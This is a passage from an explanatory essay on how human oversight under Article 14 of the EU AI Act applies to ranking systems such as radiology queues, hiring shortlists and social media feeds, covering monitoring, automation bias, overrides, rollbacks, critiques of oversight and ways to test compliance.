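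The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, comes closer to a rule about ranking. It would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children solely on the basis of engagement signals. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Its effect will depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, since a platform could add one other signal with a tiny weight and produce almost the same feed.

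### Inspection by a security partner in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, but it has an arrangement for inspecting TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the US app. A joint venture took over in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%. The software company Oracle is the venture's "trusted security partner". According to the venture's announcement, the venture will retrain the algorithm on US users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud, and continually review its source code with Oracle's help.

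In principle, this gives Oracle closer and more continuous access than an EU auditor who visits once a year. But Oracle's national security task is to protect users' data and keep a foreign government from influencing the algorithm, and a feed could pass that inspection while showing a teenager 1,200 sad videos a month. Little is publicly known about which tests Oracle runs or what it has found. Oracle also owns 15% of the venture, so it has a financial interest in the service it inspects.

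In the United States, the public has learned more about TikTok from journalists and lawsuits. Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, which is how the figures on screen breaks came out. But so far Chapman and Steinberg have found little in those documents about the risks of the recommender system itself.

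## Can the powers in Article 14 be exercised over a ranking?

Article 14 describes an overseer who can monitor a system, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An overseer can use all five powers over a complete queue because every entry is visible. Most of the powers cannot be used on candidates below a shortlist's cut-off unless the employer finds a way to see them. An overseer of a feed can use the powers only on the ranking rule and on measurements of its effects. The article does not apply to most feeds, but it does cover some job advertising.

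### Monitoring the system

A radiology department can monitor its queue well because somebody eventually reads every scan. Suppose the scans that turn out to be urgent are usually around third in the queue and wait 20 minutes. If their average place slips to 11th one week, the wait rises to 100 minutes, and the overseer knows something is wrong without needing to understand the model.

An employer gets this kind of feedback only on the files that a recruiter opens. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist for recruitment software built on language models. One item is whether the software logs borderline cases, such as a candidate just below the cut-off. Such a log helps only if someone reads the logged files. It would also miss an applicant ranked 400th because the software misread a degree, so the employer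 still needs someone to read a random sample of all the rejected files.

Monitoring a feed means watching figures such as prevalence, exposure and what users see over a month. A page of a feed takes effect within seconds, so whatever the overseer notices can only improve later pages. Baum and Laux call oversight *asynchronous* if the overseer reviews past outputs and corrects future ones, and *synchronous* if the overseer can act before an output takes effect. Oversight is synchronous when, for example, a radiologist moves a misplaced scan that is still waiting, or an employer holds a shortlist for a day before sending the invitations.

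### Resisting over-reliance

Overseers are supposed to stay aware of automation bias, although the hiring experiments gave little evidence that awareness is enough. The bias they need to watch for depends on the ranking. For example, a radiologist who reaches the 35th scan knows that the software rated it harmless, and may read it faster as a result. The department could have a second radiologist reread some of the bottom scans without knowing their rank.

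A recruiter can rely too much on the cut-off as well as on the order. They may read 40 files carefully, disagree with the software about half of them, and still never wonder whether the other 460 were worth opening.

Nobody at the company accepts or rejects individual placements in a feed, so this bias may instead lead staff to trust their dashboard too much. For example, if software labels the topic of each video and the chart for dieting videos stays flat, staff may conclude that nothing has changed even though the software has failed to recognise a new trend.

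Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this part of Article 14 as a duty to display a notice, and argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias. They also warn of overcorrection, where overseers discount the software too much. A recruiter who rejects some suggestions just to look independent may also harm good applicants.

### Interpreting a place in a list

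A scan placed last in a radiologist's queue will be read later than the others, but the patient may still be ill. An applicant's place on a shortlist depends on who else applied, so explaining the applicant's score is not enough to explain their place. If the software reports that an applicant lost points for lacking a certificate, the recruiter still cannot tell whether those points kept the applicant off the shortlist. It would be more useful to know that the applicant missed the cut-off by 0.002 and that 30 others were within 0.01 of it.

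Explanations can also be wrong. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they use another company's language model to write the explanations and, if so, whether they have considered that the explanations may be unreliable.

Overseers must also interpret figures about whole lists, which are all they have to go on when they oversee a feed. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and four men and three women get interviews. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list misses that threshold. But nobody can divide seven interviews more evenly than four and three, so any list of seven would miss it. If the same rates held over 100 such vacancies, with interviews for 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, chance would be very unlikely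 to explain the difference.

Laux and Ruschemeier use the example to show that the provider's threshold does not settle whether the selection was fair. The overseer also has to consider EU discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context than on statistics. An overseer could therefore read the figure correctly and still not know whether to act.

### Three ways to override

An overseer can override a ranking by moving one entry, by re-ranking the list under a constraint, or by changing the rule.

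| Override | What it changes | Who else it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one entry | One place in one list | Everyone whom the entry passes | Until the next ranking |
| Re-ranking under a constraint | Every list that breaks the constraint | Mostly entries near the limit | Until someone lifts the constraint |
| Changing the rule | Potentially every list | Potentially everyone | Until the next change |

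**Moving one entry** works best in a queue. If a radiologist moves a scan showing a brain bleed from 40th place to first, that patient waits six and a half hours less and each of the other 39 waits ten minutes more. The total waiting time stays the same, but the harm is much smaller if none of the others is urgent. On a shortlist of ten, moving someone up from 40th pushes out the person in tenth place, though the employer can often avoid this by interviewing an eleventh candidate. In a feed, moving one post for one user changes a page that the system will replace at the next visit.

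**Re-ranking under a constraint** means that the overseer sets a condition and the software finds the best order that meets it. A hospital could require that no scan wait longer than four hours, whatever its score. A video service could allow each user at most three dieting videos a day. In the earlier example, ten applicants have scores from 0.80 down to 0.71, and the first five are all from group A. If the recruiter invites five and the overseer requires at least two from group B, the applicants with 0.75 and 0.74 replace those with 0.77 and 0.76. The total score of the five invited applicants falls from 3.90 to 3.86, about 1%.

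Most of this loss falls on two people, even though the total looks small. If the groups are men and women, the constraint may also be unlawful, since EU law restricts automatic preference for one sex in hiring. An overseer who suspects that the scores are biased would do better to find the cause and correct it for everyone.

**Changing the rule** does that. The employer might remove a penalty for career gaps, rank last month's 500 applicants again and read the files that enter or leave the top 40. On a feed, a change to the rule is the only override that reaches all users, which also makes it the riskiest. If staff reduce the weight on viewing time to limit dieting videos, they also change how much news, sport and music everyone sees. They can test the new rule on old records and then on a small share of users before extending it. If a learned model has no weight to change, the company has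 to retrain it or add a separate step after it.

Article 14 also mentions reversing an output. Whether this is possible depends on what has already happened. The hospital cannot give a patient back the hours spent waiting, and a platform cannot undo having shown an item to a user, though it can stop showing it. An employer can still invite a rejected applicant if the job is open.

Overrides can unintentionally change the rule that produces the ranking. Punzi and colleagues ask whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases, whether the system logs what they do, and whether their judgements feed into later updates. If those judgements do feed into updates, a recruiter who keeps moving up people from one university may train the software to do the same. Somebody should review the overrides before the model is trained on them.

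### China's rule on manual intervention

China already requires companies to set up mechanisms for people to intervene manually in recommendation systems and for users to make their own choices. The requirement is in Article 11 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies and in effect since March 2022. The same article requires companies to present information that conforms to "mainstream" values in prominent places, such as home pages, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows.

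Manual control looks more feasible for a shared ranking than for a personalised feed. Millions of people may see the same list of 50 trending searches, so an editor can read all of it and change it in minutes. A company could use the same mechanism to keep a dangerous hoax off the list.

However, the rule mainly serves the state's control over public opinion. In practice the authorities decide which values are mainstream, and the person who intervenes is expected to promote them. Another article of the rules forbids companies from manipulating search rankings or trending lists to influence public opinion themselves. The rules do give users some protection, including a right to switch off personalised recommendations. But human intervention in a ranking is a safeguard only if the law also specifies whom it should protect. Oversight under the EU's Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety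 and fundamental rights, and an overseer who moved posts up to please a government would not be protecting any of them.

### Stopping a system that must produce some order

According to the wording on the European Commission's page, the overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A factory machine can stand still safely, but if ranking software stops, people will still deal with the scans, applicants or posts in some order.

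The usual fallback for a queue is order of arrival. If urgency is unrelated to arrival time, an urgent scan among 40 will wait 195 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes when the software is working. Pressing the button is therefore a mistake unless the fault makes the software worse than order of arrival, or a nurse can quickly sort the scans by hand. If the software fails on only one type of scan, the hospital could send that type straight to a radiologist and leave the rest in the queue.

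An employer can safely stop the system if it has not yet rejected anyone. It can then read all 500 files, which takes nearly 17 hours, or return to an earlier version of the software. Stopping doesn't help applicants the employer has already rejected using the faulty version. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they will handle cases processed before the system stopped, and the answer may matter more to applicants than the stop button. An employer that kept the files could rank them again and contact anyone who should have been shortlisted, at least if the job is still open.

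Stopping a feed usually means a *rollback*, a return to the last version that worked. The company has to keep a complete copy of that version, including its models, weights and filters. When staff detect a fault, they freeze further changes, send users' requests to the old version, and check that the figures return to normal. They also keep the faulty version and its logs to find the cause.

A rollback restores the earlier rule but not the conditions under which it worked. Users may have followed new accounts because of the faulty version, and their viewing history now includes its recommendations. The earlier version will use both the new follows and the changed history. It may also have the same fault, if nobody noticed it at the time.

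If no earlier version is safe, the company can switch to a simpler order, such as the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This needs no predictions, but it favours whoever posts most often. Sorting by popularity would put a false story that is already spreading at the top. The company could also show nothing until the user searches, though search results need an order too. The company should choose and test its fallback before an emergency, as it would any other ranking rule.

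Stopping one part of the system is often enough. A platform could suspend recommendations from accounts that users do not follow, or stop using viewing time to rank content for people under 18. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed that a company can make changes like these to a live feed. Staff can also set a limit in advance, so that the system returns to the previous version if, say, reports of violent videos double within an hour. Baum and Laux call this kind of control *anticipatory*, because people set the limits before the system acts and revise them later. It suits a feed better than a stop button, which someone has to be available to press at any hour.

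### Does oversight have to reach each output?

In the influential *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that regulators should examine how companies design and run the whole moderation system. Lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a series of small court cases, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and the author can appeal. Douek considers this misleading because companies make the important choices earlier, when they design their rules and software and decide which kinds of mistake to tolerate. More appeals would correct some individual mistakes but leave those choices unchanged.

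Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion about AI oversight in general. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a running process and able to substantially reduce its risks by intervening. The process runs without the overseer, who need not take part in every decision. Someone who must approve each output but never thinks about any of them is part of the process but does not oversee it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), likewise says in a non-binding guide that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

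A system can improve, though, and still treat many people badly. If a platform wrongly demotes 2% of 10 million posts and then halves that rate, it still wrongly demotes 100,000 posts, and their authors don't get a hearing just because the rate fell. Companies also choose most of the figures that a system's reviewers see. A complaint can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. Mekić, for example, sought an explanation from X and uncovered a restriction that it had not told him about.

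There are reasons other than accuracy to involve people in individual decisions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a human may have in an automated process. Two help the system work: correcting errors and taking over in an emergency. Three concern the people it affects: protecting their dignity, giving reasons that make a decision legitimate, and taking responsibility for it. The other four are slowing the process down, standing in for human values, helping people deal with the system, and keeping a job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because each needs different skills and conditions.

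Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that empathy can make a decision fairer, as when a teacher asks why a student is doing badly and learns that the student cares for siblings at home. A recruiter who reads about a career gap could similarly recognise that the applicant was looking after a parent. Corrêa and colleagues think the AI Act only partly supports this aim, in part because it says too little about how organisations should arrange oversight.

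But having a person involved does not guarantee any of this. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each of 500 files shows little empathy and could not give reasons afterwards. In a feed, there is usually nobody to show empathy to, because a user does not experience the 17th video as a decision about them.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Finding errors and bias in a ranking mostly requires examining the system, because the evidence comes from comparing many people. Giving reasons and hearing objections requires a person who deals with the individual, but that person's involvement can come after the ranking and be limited to high-stakes cases. Someone rejected for a job should be able to reach such a person, but a user who dislikes a recommended video needs a working "not interested" button more than someone to hear their objection.

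Article 14 mainly concerns the first job. It does require that the overseer be able to override an output "in any particular situation", but not that they review every output. This power is of little use unless complaints, alerts or samples bring bad outputs to the overseer's attention. Other provisions cover the second job, including Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

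The same person often takes part in a process and oversees it. A recruiter who picks ten names from a ranked list, for example, may also be the official overseer. Baum and Laux accept this arrangement but warn that it can weaken the distance oversight requires. They suggest adding independent layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual cases, another looks for patterns, and a third verifies that legal and organisational requirements are met.

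### The danger of false reassurance

Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies then do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency can buy poor software, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when it fails.

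*Humanwashing* also cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the people were better. As software improves, adding a person to each decision may therefore do more harm than good. The legal side of Green's objection can also apply to rankings. Under New York's hiring law, an employer can avoid the audit by giving enough weight to other factors, including a recruiter's opinion.

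Article 14 is less open to this objection than many of the policies Green had in mind. It requires oversight in addition to the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and under the Commission's draft guidance a provider cannot avoid those requirements by promising a human check. The overseer's job is to notice when the software has gone wrong systematically, which a study of average accuracy does not measure. An overseer does not have to be more accurate than the software on ordinary cases to do this. Without an overseer, an audit may find a fault that nobody has the authority to correct.

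Still, this only shows that the Act could avoid false reassurance. Green does not propose removing people either, but wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight works. It is just as reasonable to ask an employer for that evidence.

### How could anyone test compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but an organisation could meet every item even if its overseer fails to notice any faults. Researchers can instead give overseers a system with known faults and count how many they catch. This gives better evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another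 workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer.

The checklist by Punzi and colleagues is a detailed example of the first approach. They developed it with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and it breaks seven articles and an annex of the AI Act into 94 requirements and 488 questions. The 40 questions on Article 14 are detailed enough to reveal when a provider has not thought about overrides or what happens after a halt. But a provider can answer most of them with a description, and none covers the share of faults that overseers detect. Punzi and colleagues have yet to test the checklist with users in real recruitment, and they want to involve job applicants in developing it further.

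Some providers will not know the answers. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's language model is responsible for compliance, but may have only general information about how that model works. If the model changes, the same file may get a different rank even if the software company changes nothing. Under the Act, the two firms should settle access to information by contract, but a small software company may find it difficult to negotiate with a large AI developer.

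A European standard should eventually make the test clearer. Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft on human oversight for comment on 7 August 2026 and closed its consultation on 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The published contents list has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Another heading covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently do not expect a person to approve every output. There are also headings for testing for automation bias and for the move to a safe state.

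The draft is not specific to any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, so it may contain little about the particular problems of rankings. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote on AI standards if the consultation goes well. In that case, they will deal with the comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the standard on human oversight takes this route, a gap pointed out in September could remain in the first edition.

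Employers and providers can run an experiment without waiting for the standard. Suppose an employer takes 50 past vacancies, ranks 25 of them with a version of the software that secretly penalises career gaps, and asks an overseer which rankings are faulty. If the overseer identifies 15 of the 25 and wrongly suspects five of the other 25, the detection rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 20%. With so few vacancies, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%. The employer could repeat the test with an overseer who also sees random files from below the cut-off, to find out whether seeing those files helps. Reading 40 files for each of 50 vacancies would take 67 hours, which is too long for a monthly test.

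A platform can run a drill on a copy of its feed by introducing a fault without warning and measuring how long staff take to notice it and roll back. At 500 million impressions a day, a real fault would affect the ranking of about 10 million impressions in half an hour. A hospital could test its queue in the same way with invented scans, provided they do not delay real patients. AESIA lists "forced error" among its oversight measures, which presumably means planting mistakes.

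Langer and colleagues note that people often disagree about the right answer, especially on fairness. Planting a fault also helps with this problem, because the tester who added the penalty knows which rankings contain it. But the experiment shows only whether overseers find the kinds of fault that the tester thought of, and overseers who know about a test may be more alert than usual.

Records of ordinary work are a useful check on this. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, but that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of many decisions. If the log shows that a recruiter approved a shortlist of 40 candidates four minutes after opening it, the recruiter spent an average of at most six seconds on each file, even if the checklist shows that the recruiter was trained.
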